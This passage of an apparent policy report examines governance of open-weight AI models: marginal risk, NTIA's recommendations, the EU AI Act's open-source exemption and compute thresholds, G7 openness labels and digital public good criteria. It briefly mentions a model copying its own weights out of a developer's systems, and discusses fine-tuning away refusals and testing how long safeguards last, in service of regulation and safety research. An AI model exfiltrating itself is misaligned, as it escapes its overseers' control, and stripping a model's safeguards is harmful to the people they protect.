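Even an accurate measurement of marginal risk can mislead if the baseline rises with each release. Suppose each new release raises the expected harm from some kind of attack by 5% over the previous level. Every release could pass a test that measured only the latest increase, but after 15 releases the expected harm would have roughly doubled (1.05^15 ≈ 2.08). These numbers are invented, and real increases would be uneven.

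The moving baseline also makes the result of the test depend on timing. The first open model with a dangerous skill adds a lot of risk, while an equally capable one published a month later adds little because the skill is already available. A developer could fail the test only because it was first, so its competitors would have a reason to wait until someone else had released a similar model.

Withholding a model prevents little harm if people can already download a comparable one. OpenAI made a version of this argument when it published the full GPT-2. The argument works best for a single developer, who cannot control what others do. A government, or an international body awarding a designation to many developers, influences the whole series of releases and has to consider their total risk. It could compare each model with conditions on a fixed date, or set a ceiling on overall risk, though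 the fixed-date comparison would become less informative as defences and other technologies changed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* endorses the objection. It treats marginal risk as one useful approach that is complicated in practice. Developers' release frameworks from 2026 still rely on marginal risk. The report also advises developers to assess open-weight models before releasing them.

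### What NTIA recommended

In July 2024, after receiving 332 public comments, NTIA published the report that Biden had ordered. Its central finding was that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. NTIA (2024) advised monitoring the risks without restricting the models then available.

The monitoring was meant to help the government decide whether to act. The government would first collect evidence by supporting research, encouraging standards and, if appropriate, requiring audits of powerful models, including closed ones. It would also draw up indicators and thresholds of risk. Officials would then evaluate the evidence, including by measuring how long open models took to match the abilities of leading closed ones. If the risks grew, the government could restrict access to certain weights or choose a milder remedy.

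Under NTIA's demanding definition of marginal risk, a danger from open weights counted only if it exceeded the danger from closed models, from other technologies or smaller AI models, and from weights already in circulation. The baseline therefore changed as more models were released. NTIA included published models in the comparison because a restriction works best on weights that are not yet public, but it warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another.

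NTIA thought that help with deceptive messages, such as phishing, might be the most significant cyber risk that open weights added in the near term. This is consistent with the gaps that Kapoor and colleagues found in Hazell's study, because a risk can be the largest of its kind while its size remains unknown. NTIA also concluded that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than information on the internet did. The extra safeguards that companies introduced in 2025 make that conclusion a poor guide to current models.

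NTIA recognised two weaknesses in its approach. The presidential order covered models with at least tens of billions of weights, so the report left out many capable smaller ones. Better training methods were also likely to make that size limit less meaningful. The second weakness was that research on published models reveals little about the next release. NTIA warned that without better monitoring, evidence that would justify restricting a model might emerge only after its release.

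The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the delay NTIA wanted to measure is now short, at least for cyber capabilities. Tests on a leading closed model can therefore warn of what open models may soon be able to do, but governments have only a few months to respond. *Beyond the Binary* proposes setting the conditions for release in advance, with tiers that depend on demonstrated safety and the risks of the particular context.

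## The European Union's exemption for open-source models, 2024 to 2026

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, shortly after NTIA published its report. NTIA wanted more evidence before anyone restricted open weights. The Act instead set duties for the developers of large models and exempted open-source releases from some of them. Whether a developer qualifies for the exemption depends on the model's licence, what information the developer publishes and whether it charges for the model. The exemption does not cover the most capable models.

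### Which duties the exemption removes

The duties fall on providers of "general-purpose" models, which can perform many different tasks and serve as a component in many products. As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) classify a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

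A provider is any person or organisation, wherever based, that develops a model or has one developed and offers it in the EU under its own name. Uploading weights to a public repository, even for free, counts as offering the model and makes the developer the provider rather than the repository. The rules therefore also cover Chinese and American open-weight models.

| Duty | Other general-purpose models | Open-source models | Models with systemic risk, open or closed |
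|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators, including test results | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack | No | No | Yes |

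The copyright policy must cover, among other things, how the developer identifies and respects publishers' objections to the use of their work. The training summary must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow an official template, according to the text of the law on the European Commission's *Article 53* page.

The European Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open models contribute to research and economic growth, and that a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already been transparent. The two copyright-related duties still apply because an open release reveals little about the training data. An open release also reveals little about the developer's safety testing, yet the exemption removes the duty to keep a record of that testing for regulators. Outsiders can run their own tests on published weights, but they can't tell from the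 weights which tests the developer ran or what it found.

### The conditions for qualifying

A developer gets the exemption only if the model's licence lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model, including changed versions. The European Commission lists restrictions that disqualify a licence, including research-only terms, bans on redistribution, separate licences for particular commercial uses, and extra conditions for companies above a certain number of users. The user limit would disqualify Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.2 licences, which set a threshold of 700 million monthly users.

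Developers can check who is downloading a model and still qualify for the exemption, as long as they don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. But if they collect personal data in return for access and use it for anything other than the model's security, such as marketing, the Commission treats the data as payment and the model doesn't qualify.

Charging for the model also ends the exemption. The Commission counts several indirect charges too, such as making the model free for academic use but charging for commercial use, requiring users to buy a support contract, or hosting the model only on a site that charges users or shows them advertisements. Optional paid services are acceptable if the model is fully usable without them, so a company can give away its weights and sell hosting or fine-tuning, which is a common way to earn money from an open model.

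Finally, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture, and usage information covering at least the model's inputs and outputs, capabilities, limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a product. Training code and safety test results are not on the list.

### Whether a licence may forbid dangerous uses

In one passage of its guidelines, the European Commission says licences should allow use without restrictions, apart from terms on crediting the developer and on passing the model on under comparable conditions. A later passage, in tension with the first, allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" for areas where use "would pose a significant risk to public safety, security, or fundamental rights". Such terms must be proportionate to the risk, be based on objective criteria and not unfairly target particular users.

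The later passage is more specific, so developers can probably rely on it. A model could therefore be open source under EU law but not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition.

The guidelines don't assess any particular licence, so it is less certain which restrictions they would tolerate. BLOOM's ban on exploiting minors looks acceptable. Its ban on medical advice is more doubtful, because it covers even careful uses and a regulator could find that disproportionate. Llama 2's ban on using the model to improve competing language models would be hard to defend as a safety term, because it protects Meta's business.

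A developer can therefore forbid some dangerous uses in its licence without losing the exemption, but such terms are not required and bring no extra benefit.

### Where the exemption ends

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as risk that is specific to the most capable models and could seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, and can adjust the threshold as technology changes.

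Developers have to estimate the total before the main training run starts. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that they will. For many language models, a short formula gives a good approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text, image or sound it is trained on. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per weight to process a token and four to work out how each weight should change. "Active" matters for models with a mixture-of-experts design, which use only some of their weights for each token.

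Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab released on 15 July 2026, falls close to the line. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives its licence as Apache 2.0, which is permissive. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, quotes the company's description of a model with 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active. SiliconANGLE (2026) attributes the figure of about 45 trillion training tokens to the company as well. The estimate is then:

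6 × (41 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

The European Commission states the formula with total rather than active parameters, but only for dense models, in which every weight is used to process every token. Using all 975 billion parameters would give 2.6 × 10^26, about 24 times the result of the first calculation. The Commission's general method multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass, which supports counting only the active weights.

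The estimate for Inkling is only 11% above the threshold. A model with the same number of active weights would stay below it if trained on fewer than about 40.7 trillion tokens. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%, which here gives a range of about 0.8 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^25. Rounding in the published figures adds a little more uncertainty.

Most of what the formula omits would raise the total. Developers have to count fine-tuning, which the 45 trillion tokens may or may not include, and the operations used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples they later discarded. The formula also leaves out calculations that grow with the length of the input. These can be substantial for a model that accepts a million tokens at once, as Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* says Inkling does. Inkling is therefore more likely above the line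 than below it, but only the company's training records could confirm this.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) names an authorised representative, which an exempt open-source developer would not need. The company may consider its model to be above the threshold at which the exemption ends, or it may have named one as a precaution.

A developer whose model is above the threshold can still argue that it should not be classed as having systemic risk. The Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, a standard the European Commission expects to rise over time. Thinking Machines could cite its own statement, quoted by Willison, that Inkling "is not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". But the developer has to supply the evidence, and the duties apply while the Commission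 considers it. The Commission also does not accept safeguards as grounds for leaving the class. This is particularly sensible for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights may be able to remove the safeguards.

### Safety duties without control over use

Developers of systemic-risk models can show that they meet their duties by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its safety and security chapter sets out measures for the duties in the last row of the table. A company that doesn't sign the code must explain how it complies by other means, and the European Commission warns that such a company may face more requests for information and access to its models. For signatories, the Commission focuses on checking whether they follow the code and may take their commitments into account when setting a fine.

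The Act applies these duties throughout a model's life, including while people are using it. That is awkward for a developer who can't see who is using the model or for what. Evaluation is the easiest duty to meet, since the developer can do it before release and can include versions with the safeguards removed. Reducing risk after release is much harder, since users don't have to install a corrected version.

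The developer must also track and report serious incidents. Without usage logs, a developer of open weights depends largely on outsiders such as researchers, hosting platforms, customers and the press to learn of incidents, so it may never hear about one or may not know which derivative model was involved.

Cybersecurity matters a great deal until the weights are public, because a theft would take away the developer's choice of whether and when to publish, and would defeat a staged release. It matters less after publication, when nobody needs to steal the weights. The Commission counts it as a serious incident if someone steals the weights or if a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems.

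The Commission can require a provider to recall a model from the market, but a recall would not remove copies that people had already downloaded. In practice, the developer of a downloadable model therefore has to do most of the safety work before releasing it.

Developers below the threshold can sign up to the safety commitments voluntarily. Doing so would bring an open-source developer closer to a "responsible" status than the exemption does, because the commitments concern risk.

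### When someone who changes a model becomes its provider

The European Commission treats someone who modifies a model as the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects how general, capable or risky the model is. It did not want to treat each of the thousands of people who fine-tune open models as a provider. As a rough guide, a change is significant if it used more than a third of the computing operations used to train the original model. If the person can't find out or estimate the original model's figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

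A new provider of an ordinary model has to document only the changes and the data used for them. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, so the new provider must notify the Commission and meet the full set of safety duties.

For Inkling, the threshold of a third of the original training compute is about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, or roughly 15 trillion tokens at the same compute per token. Fine-tuning it to remove its refusals, using 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, would take about 2.5 × 10^18 operations, around 1.5 million times less than the threshold. The numbers of examples and tokens are invented, but the experiments that Tse and colleagues cited suggest that removing safeguards can take very little training.

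The test is therefore better at identifying a company that substantially retrains a model than someone who makes a model dangerous with little compute. The Commission could still argue that removing safeguards significantly changes the risk, since the compute figure is only indicative. It concedes that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

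The Commission justifies the rule for systemic-risk models by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. This suggests that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. If so, a developer that publishes weights should expect people to fine-tune away the model's safeguards and include this in its risk assessment before release.

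### A licence and a compute count in place of a safety test

The exemption is not evidence that a release was responsible. A developer could train a model with 10^24 operations, well below the systemic-risk threshold, run no safety tests, and still qualify by publishing it free of charge under Apache 2.0 with the required information. Another developer could use the same amount of compute, test its model carefully, and publish the weights for research use only. That developer would not qualify because its licence is restrictive, and would have to keep documentation for regulators.

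The compute threshold is useful because developers can't avoid it by choosing a particular licence, and they can calculate in advance whether a model will cross it. But it measures the amount of computation used in training, which the European Commission itself calls "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. Better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another, often a stronger one. The Commission doesn't require the developer to count the operations used to train the imitated model, so a distilled model could acquire dangerous skills while staying far below the threshold. The Commission could still place that model in the systemic-risk class individually if it learned of those skills in time.

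Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that ambiguities in how developers count compute could create loopholes. They want rules that are hard to game and do not discourage developers from reducing risks. The Commission's method does well on the second point because it excludes compute used to evaluate a model or attack it to find flaws, so a developer near the threshold has no reason to test less to stay under it.

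The exemption gives developers a legal motive for openwashing, in addition to the marketing one. The Commission's conditions limit this by excluding models whose licences restrict use to research or set user thresholds, whatever the developer calls them. But the conditions tolerate safety terms, so a company could argue that a commercial restriction is a safety measure.

It can be hard to tell which terms apply to a model such as Inkling. NVIDIA (2026), which also offers the model, lists both the Apache licence and an acceptable use policy from Thinking Machines among its references. If the policy covers only Thinking Machines' hosted services, it does not affect the exemption. If it also binds people who download the weights, its restrictions must meet the Commission's conditions for safety terms.

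The guidelines do not require a developer to have its licence approved before relying on the exemption. A company that builds on the model and thinks the developer wrongly withheld documentation can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. A developer that falsely claims the exemption avoids only some documentation and possibly having to appoint a representative. Any duties for systemic-risk models still apply.

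### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that rules for certain high-risk AI systems had been postponed to December 2027. The enforcement date for general-purpose models did not change. Developers of models on the market before August 2025, including many open-weight models, have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

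The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety duties. The office also opened a complaint tool and two channels, one for whistleblowers and one for companies that build on other developers' models.

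Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some leading developers how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. A developer of open weights can answer the last question fully only for copies it hosts. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including developers that had not published the training summary. Open-source developers must still publish that summary, which is one of the few duties the Commission can enforce against them when their models fall below the systemic-risk threshold.

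Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, did not name the companies that received questions. The reported requests concerned safety, security and copyright. None involved a developer accused of falsely claiming to be open source, so the Commission's reading of the licence conditions has not yet been tested in public.

Checking developers' claims would take many staff. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In November, several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell sent EU leaders an open letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They objected that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims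 about compute and test results. For a model as close to the threshold as Inkling, a modest error in the developer's own count of compute could decide whether any of the safety duties apply.

Investigations may also take years. Rijo (2026) reported in October, in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, that draft procedural rules would let six kinds of investigative step restart the five-year period for imposing fines, up to a ten-year limit. That would give the AI Office more time to punish a breach, but by the time it does, people may have copied and modified an open-weight model many times.

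## Labels for openness and the digital public good designation, 2024 to 2026

Under EU law, a developer's duties depend on whether its model is open source. Outside that law, several organisations have defined openness labels that anyone can use. A UN-backed alliance also awards "digital public good" status, which requires both an open licence and steps to prevent harm.

### The Open Source AI Definition and the quarrel over data

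The Open Source Initiative spent two years working with outside groups before it released its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition requires developers to grant broad freedoms of use and provide the materials people need to modify a system in practice. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, an assessment by the United Nations University, lists these materials as the weights, the code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition has no intermediate grades of openness.

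The rule on data caused a lasting dispute because developers can meet it by describing their training data instead of releasing it. *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, describes two camps. Purists object that nobody can independently replicate a model without its training data, so a project that withholds the data should not count as open source. Pragmatists answer that the data's licensing is complicated and the datasets are too large to publish in practice. RedMonk considers both objections legitimate and doubts that one definition could satisfy both camps.

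Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient records and publishes a good description of how it selected and cleaned them. A second hospital could use the description to train a similar model on its own patients' records. But without access to the original records, outsiders could not check them for errors or missing groups of patients.

The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, released its Model Openness Framework in 2024. The framework divides a model release into 17 components, including the architecture, weights, training code, datasets, evaluation results and research paper. An assessor checks whether the developer has published each component and whether its licence is open. The results place the model in one of three classes. "Open Model" covers the model itself and basic documentation, "Open Tooling" adds the code used to train and test it, and "Open Science"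 adds the training data and the research record. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* explains that the framework uses classes rather than a calculated score so that developers can see what to publish next to move up.

### The G7's four labels

On 29 May 2026, the G7 ministers responsible for digital policy and technology agreed on common terms for open AI in their *Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language*. Over three months, the Open Source Initiative (2026) helped to draft the document, and it also took part in the negotiations. The ministers treat openness as a spectrum and propose four labels, all for models that are free of charge.

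| Label | Weights and code to run the model | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Required | Required | All of it | Open source |
| Open Source AI | Required | Required | All of it, unless sharing is legally or technically impossible; the developer must then describe the missing data in detail | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Required | Not required | Not required | Open source |
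| Weights Available AI | Required | Not required | Not required | Restricts use, for example by purpose, by country or for commercial users |

These names have narrower meanings than in everyday use. The G7's scheme classes Llama 2 as only Weights Available because Meta's licence restricts who may use it and for what, although people often call any model with downloadable weights "open-weight".

The glossary seems intended to require a developer that relies on the data exception to describe all its training data, including the part it cannot share. The description would cover where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer would also have to list any data that others can get publicly or from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to find it. It is unclear whether these details are compulsory because of a drafting slip in the glossary,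 which says the information "must should include" them.

The Open Source Initiative notes that the G7 allows fewer reasons for withholding data than its own definition does. A model whose developer keeps the data secret to stay ahead of competitors would not qualify as Open Source AI. In practice, the exception's scope depends on what counts as "legally impossible", which the ministers did not define. Much training text comes from copyrighted web pages that developers may have no right to republish, and developers can also buy data under contracts that forbid passing it on. If both situations count, many companies could use the exception, although they would still have to publish their training code and a full description of the data.

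The Vision is a "non-binding reference" and leaves national and international rules as they are. The ministers acknowledge that governments should consider openness alongside security vulnerabilities, supply-chain risks and "dual-use concerns", which arise because the same technology can serve peaceful and harmful purposes. But the labels depend on five things: use restrictions, weights, the code to run the model, training code and training data. None of these shows what a model can do or whether anyone has tested its safety. The ministers also named no assessor, so developers label their own models, and there is no procedure for removing a label.

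The order of the labels can penalise caution. BLOOM is only Weights Available, the least open of the four, because its licence forbids harmful uses. An untested model released under Apache 2.0 would be labelled Open Weights, so a government that used the scale to measure responsibility would rate it above BLOOM.

### How many leading models qualify, and false claims of openness

RedMonk applied the G7's labels to 68 models it considered relevant to the market. It set aside 28 as closed. Of the remaining 40, half were Open Weights, half were Weights Available, and none qualified for either open-source label.

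IBM had published detailed documentation of its training methods but not the code, and Meta had published scripts for fine-tuning Llama. DeepSeek probably went furthest, publishing code for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and for distillation, but not everything needed to train its models from scratch.

RedMonk's sample left out models such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia because they were not competitive with the models it tracked. Their developers publish weights, code and data, so the count shows only that the leading developers do not meet the open-source labels. RedMonk concluded that the G7 had written down a definition of open source AI but made it irrelevant, since "open weights" would become the usual term. It thought this could be the best possible outcome, because companies could advertise their openness without weakening the meaning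 of "open source". It was less sure that the G7 could get companies to adopt the labels.

The ministers hope that clearer terms will discourage openwashing. They ask anyone who describes a model as open to state, at a minimum, which components are available and whether restrictions apply. For example, Elon Musk's company xAI presented Grok 2.5 as open source, but Tech Newsday's *xAI Issues Open-Source Grok 2.5* judged that the model fits no definition of open source because its licence is restrictive. On the G7's scale it would be Weights Available. The Vision gives buyers and journalists a common standard for challenging such a claim, but sets no penalty for ignoring that standard. Any legal consequences of a false claim come from other rules, such as general laws against misleading advertising or the conditions of the EU exemption.

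### Which terms apply to Inkling

A model can be hard to label even when its developer does not overstate its openness. Thinking Machines Lab calls Inkling, its model close to the EU's compute threshold, an "open-weights model" and not open source. The model card gives the licence as Apache 2.0, which permits any use, and mentions no other conditions. But the company has also published separate rules, which Inkling's download page links to under "Acceptable Use".

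Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) extends beyond the company's hosted service to the weights and "any modified version", and states that anyone who accesses, downloads or uses these agrees to its terms. Some of its bans concern severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on power grids. Others restrict ordinary business uses. Users may not let the model make automated decisions that affect people's rights in areas such as insurance, housing or employment, and may not generate sexually explicit material except for scientific, educational, documentary or artistic purposes.

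The policy also restricts attempts to disable the model's safeguards, but it is so badly worded that it is unclear whether this covers every attempt or only those made for a forbidden purpose. A safety researcher who removes the model's refusals in order to measure what it can do might therefore be in breach. Thinking Machines Lab can change the policy at any time, and anyone who keeps using the model accepts the new version.

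It is less clear whether these limits bind someone who downloads the weights, because Apache 2.0 contains none of them and the policy is a separate document. *Inkling - Independent Apache 2.0 Mirror*, an unofficial copy on Hugging Face, says the policy is not part of the licence. It redistributes the model under Apache 2.0 alone and reports that the original repository had no separate licence file. The policy also exempts people with whom the company has "otherwise agreed in writing", and a downloader could argue that the Apache licence is such an agreement.

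Thinking Machines Lab could reply that the policy is a second contract, which people accept by downloading the model. A court would probably ask whether the downloader had fair notice of the terms and did something to show agreement. A link at the top of a web page is weak evidence of either. The argument is weaker still against someone who got the weights from the unofficial copy and never visited the company's pages.

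One expert told the United Nations University's researchers that model weights may not fit existing copyright law or European database rights. If so, a copyright licence, whether permissive or restrictive, may give a developer little control over them. A developer who wanted to limit use would then have to rely more on contracts like this policy.

Soon after the release, a user on Inkling's Hugging Face page pointed out the conflict and asked the company either to state clearly that additional terms apply or to stop using the Apache label. The company had not answered there by 17 July, two days after the release. NVIDIA also applies its own Open Model Agreement to the copy it hosts.

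The Apache licence gives downloaders broad rights, and it is unsettled whether the use policy withdraws some of them. A company planning a product would be prudent to follow both. Inkling is Open Weights AI if only Apache 2.0 applies, but Weights Available AI fits better if the policy is also binding. The G7's glossary defines use restrictions as conditions "in the license", so a literal reading favours Open Weights. But that label alone would mislead an insurer who wanted to automate claims decisions, and the ministers also ask for transparency about "usage constraints". The most accurate description is Open Weights under Apache 2.0, with a separate use policy that may or may not be binding.

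In any case, neither open-source label fits. Thinking Machines Lab says only that its training data comes from public sources, third parties and synthetic generation. Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in the company's separate document on the data. The G7 requires a much fuller description than this, even when a developer cannot share the data.

The company tested Inkling for safety before release, including versions with the refusals suppressed. It concluded that the model gave no material help with causing harm beyond what other open-weight models already offered. Inkling's G7 label did not depend on those tests.

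### What a digital public good has to show

A UN panel defined digital public goods in 2019, and the Secretary-General's *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* of June 2020 included AI models alongside software, data, standards and content. Norway, Sierra Leone, the UN children's agency UNICEF and the Indian think tank iSPIRT set up the Digital Public Goods Alliance to put the idea into practice. Its standard has nine indicators:

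1. relevance to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 17 targets for areas such as health, education and poverty;
2. an approved open licence;
3. clear ownership;
4. platform independence, which means that any essential closed component must have a workable open alternative;
5. documentation;
6. a way to extract data that does not identify people, in a non-proprietary format;
7. compliance with privacy law and other applicable laws;
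8. use of open standards and best practices;
9. "do no harm by design".

In May 2025 the Digital Public Goods Alliance began accepting AI systems and explained how the indicators apply to them. Developers must publish the data they used to train, validate and test the system, all related code, and the model's architecture and weights. Each part needs an open licence or equivalent terms. Developers get no exception for data they cannot share, so the data rule is as strict as the one for the G7's most open label.

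The Alliance also requires documentation of the model and its data. The model documentation must cover intended uses, unsuitable uses, performance and known weaknesses. The data documentation must cover the data's sources, quality and limitations, and how the developer collected and cleaned it.

For the indicator on harm, developers must explain how they considered risk while building the system. They must cover the system's effects on vulnerable groups, its fairness, its possible misuse, the measures they took against harm, and how users can understand its output. The Alliance encourages a formal risk assessment but does not require one.

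These criteria mostly concern conduct. A developer must show that it looked for problems and dealt with those it found, but the Alliance sets no maximum level of risk. Its published requirements also do not specify a test of what the system could do after someone removed its safeguards. This may be enough for a small model that identifies crop diseases, but it would be a weak basis for approving a model that could help an attacker find flaws in software.

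The Alliance is unlikely to face that decision soon, because the leading open-weight models would first fail the data requirement. None of the 40 that RedMonk classified comes with full training data. The designation has therefore hardly tested how to judge a powerful model that is both open and potentially dangerous.

### Who reviews applications, and how a system loses the status

The secretariat of the Digital Public Goods Alliance maintains the standard and assesses applications, according to the Alliance's *The Role of Open Data in AI systems as Digital Public Goods*. Each application goes through two stages of review. Digital public good status lasts one year, after which the secretariat checks the documentation again. If a project is inactive, or its owners do not supply missing documents within 90 days of a request, the Alliance moves it to an archive. The owners can regain the status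 by showing that the project meets every requirement.

This annual check is an advantage over a label that a developer applies only once. But the reviewers rely heavily on what applicants submit. They also judge only the design of the core product, not how a ministry or charity uses it, according to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Digital Public Goods Standard*. Use is hard to track because governments can adopt these products without telling anyone. When the Alliance tried to trace 18 of its software products in 2026, it found 244 active deployments in 103 countries, but the available usage data were too fragmented to compare.

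In July 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPG Registry* listed 243 digital public goods, of which three were AI systems. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, published a few weeks earlier, put the number at zero in a foreword but said in its executive summary that "very few" systems met the standard. The foreword may have been out of date, since the Alliance still had several AI applications under review in late 2025.

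### The 2026 assessment and the argument over the threshold

The Asian Development Bank commissioned *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* to find out why so few AI systems qualify and what should change. According to ADB (2026), the bank and its UN partners launched it on 25 June. The researchers reviewed frameworks, interviewed 20 experts and surveyed 37 people from governments, the UN, companies, universities and civil society, in richer and poorer countries.

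Survey participants rated the importance of various qualities in an AI system that serves as a public good. They rated free access without interference from third parties highest, at 4.70 out of 5. They rated being free of charge lowest, at 4.03, though people in countries less prepared for AI rated it higher than others did. Participants who gave more weight to a system being open source tended to give less to public benefit, which the researchers read as a sign of tension between maximum openness and safe, beneficial results. The survey had only 37 participants, so this result is more a reason to investigate further than a finding about general opinion.

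The interviewees disagreed about whether AI needs its own definition of a digital public good. Nine wanted one, four preferred the existing definition, and seven suggested adding AI criteria to it. They also meant different things by free access. Some imagined a public utility, like water or electricity, that a government guarantees to everyone. Others thought nobody should have to ask permission to use or change a system. One developer objected even to a term that says only "don't break the law", because users would have to ask the owner which law it meant. Inkling's policy includes this kind of ban on illegal use.

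The assessment's main proposal on openness is to use the Model Openness Framework to describe how open a system is, rather than as a pass or fail test. It also recommends a route for systems whose data is too sensitive to publish, where people could get access on agreed conditions. A model trained on medical records might then qualify without exposing patients.

The Alliance rejected a sliding scale. Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026) explained in *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs* that the Alliance uses the same framework but sets the threshold at Open Science, the most demanding class. In their view, the requirements on development goals, platform independence and harm mean less if nobody can see the training data. They accept that this threshold excludes some useful systems, but would prefer to develop better ways of governing sensitive data before relaxing the rule.

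Which side is right depends on what the open data is for. If the aim is to let a health ministry rebuild a system without its original developer, the Alliance has a strong case, because the ministry needs the data itself. If the aim is to check for harm, giving qualified reviewers controlled access would achieve much of that, and publishing sensitive records could harm the people in them.

### Small teams and the advice against RAIL

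Some of the assessment's criticisms concern a group of experts that the Alliance and UNICEF convened in 2023 to advise on AI. The group recommended that developers provide evidence of testing, a risk assessment, a guide to responsible use and an estimate of the carbon emissions from training. It recognised that the paperwork and environmental reporting could overburden small teams, but suggested no lighter rules for them and no extra support beyond templates. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* warns that the standard could favour developers who already have plenty of money and staff.

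The Alliance's rules of May 2025 are somewhat lighter than the group's advice. They make the formal risk assessment optional and leave a carbon estimate off the list of minimum information. This helps small university teams but leaves reviewers with less evidence. Requirements that grew with a system's capabilities and number of users would ease the problem, since a translation tool for one language does not need the same scrutiny as a general-purpose model.

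The expert group also advised the Alliance not to accept Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which forbid harmful uses. It considered them too hard to enforce and unsuited to preventing harm, and their restrictions conflict with the Open Source Initiative's definition. BLOOM therefore cannot become a digital public good under its current RAIL licence. The group wanted developers to show what they had done to prevent harm rather than rely on users' promises.

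The United Nations University's researchers agree that such licences cannot control later misuse by themselves. One of their interviewees warned that the licences create a "false sense of security", because courts have not tested them. The researchers still see some value in RAIL as a statement of what developers expect from users, if other forms of oversight support it. They also note that the expert group rejected the licences without proposing another way to monitor harm after release or decide who is responsible once someone has adapted a model. The Alliance's annual review does not fill this gap, because it examines the product and not what people do with it.

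On 29 October 2026 the Alliance launched a *DPGs for AI Collection*, a selection of digital public goods that help people build AI responsibly. The first entries include language datasets, safety tools and a platform for comparing models, so inclusion does not mean that a product is an approved AI system. Kazakhstan, which joined the Alliance in November, plans to work with the Asian Development Bank and the United Nations University to test ways to develop and share AI-enabled public goods. The Alliance had promised to review its rule on open training data during 2026, but had not announced a result by 18 November.

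## Tests of whether a released model can stay safe, 2023 to 2026

Neither the G7's labels nor the Digital Public Goods Alliance's review requires testing what a model can do once someone has removed its safeguards. A body awarding a "responsible" status would need such a test, and would want to know how much additional training the safeguards withstand, how dangerous the model is without them, and how much it adds to what people can already download.

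### How long safeguards last under further training

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safety training. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes may make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, and won't know unless it tests the model again.

People also remove safeguards on purpose. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that developers had explicitly fine-tuned about 7,000 models on Hugging Face to lack safeguards.

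Researchers have proposed dozens of defences. Some make a model's refusals harder to train away, while "unlearning" methods try to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. To test a defence, researchers fine-tune the protected model on harmful material and count the training steps before the unwanted behaviour returns. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples and the training software then adjusts its weights.

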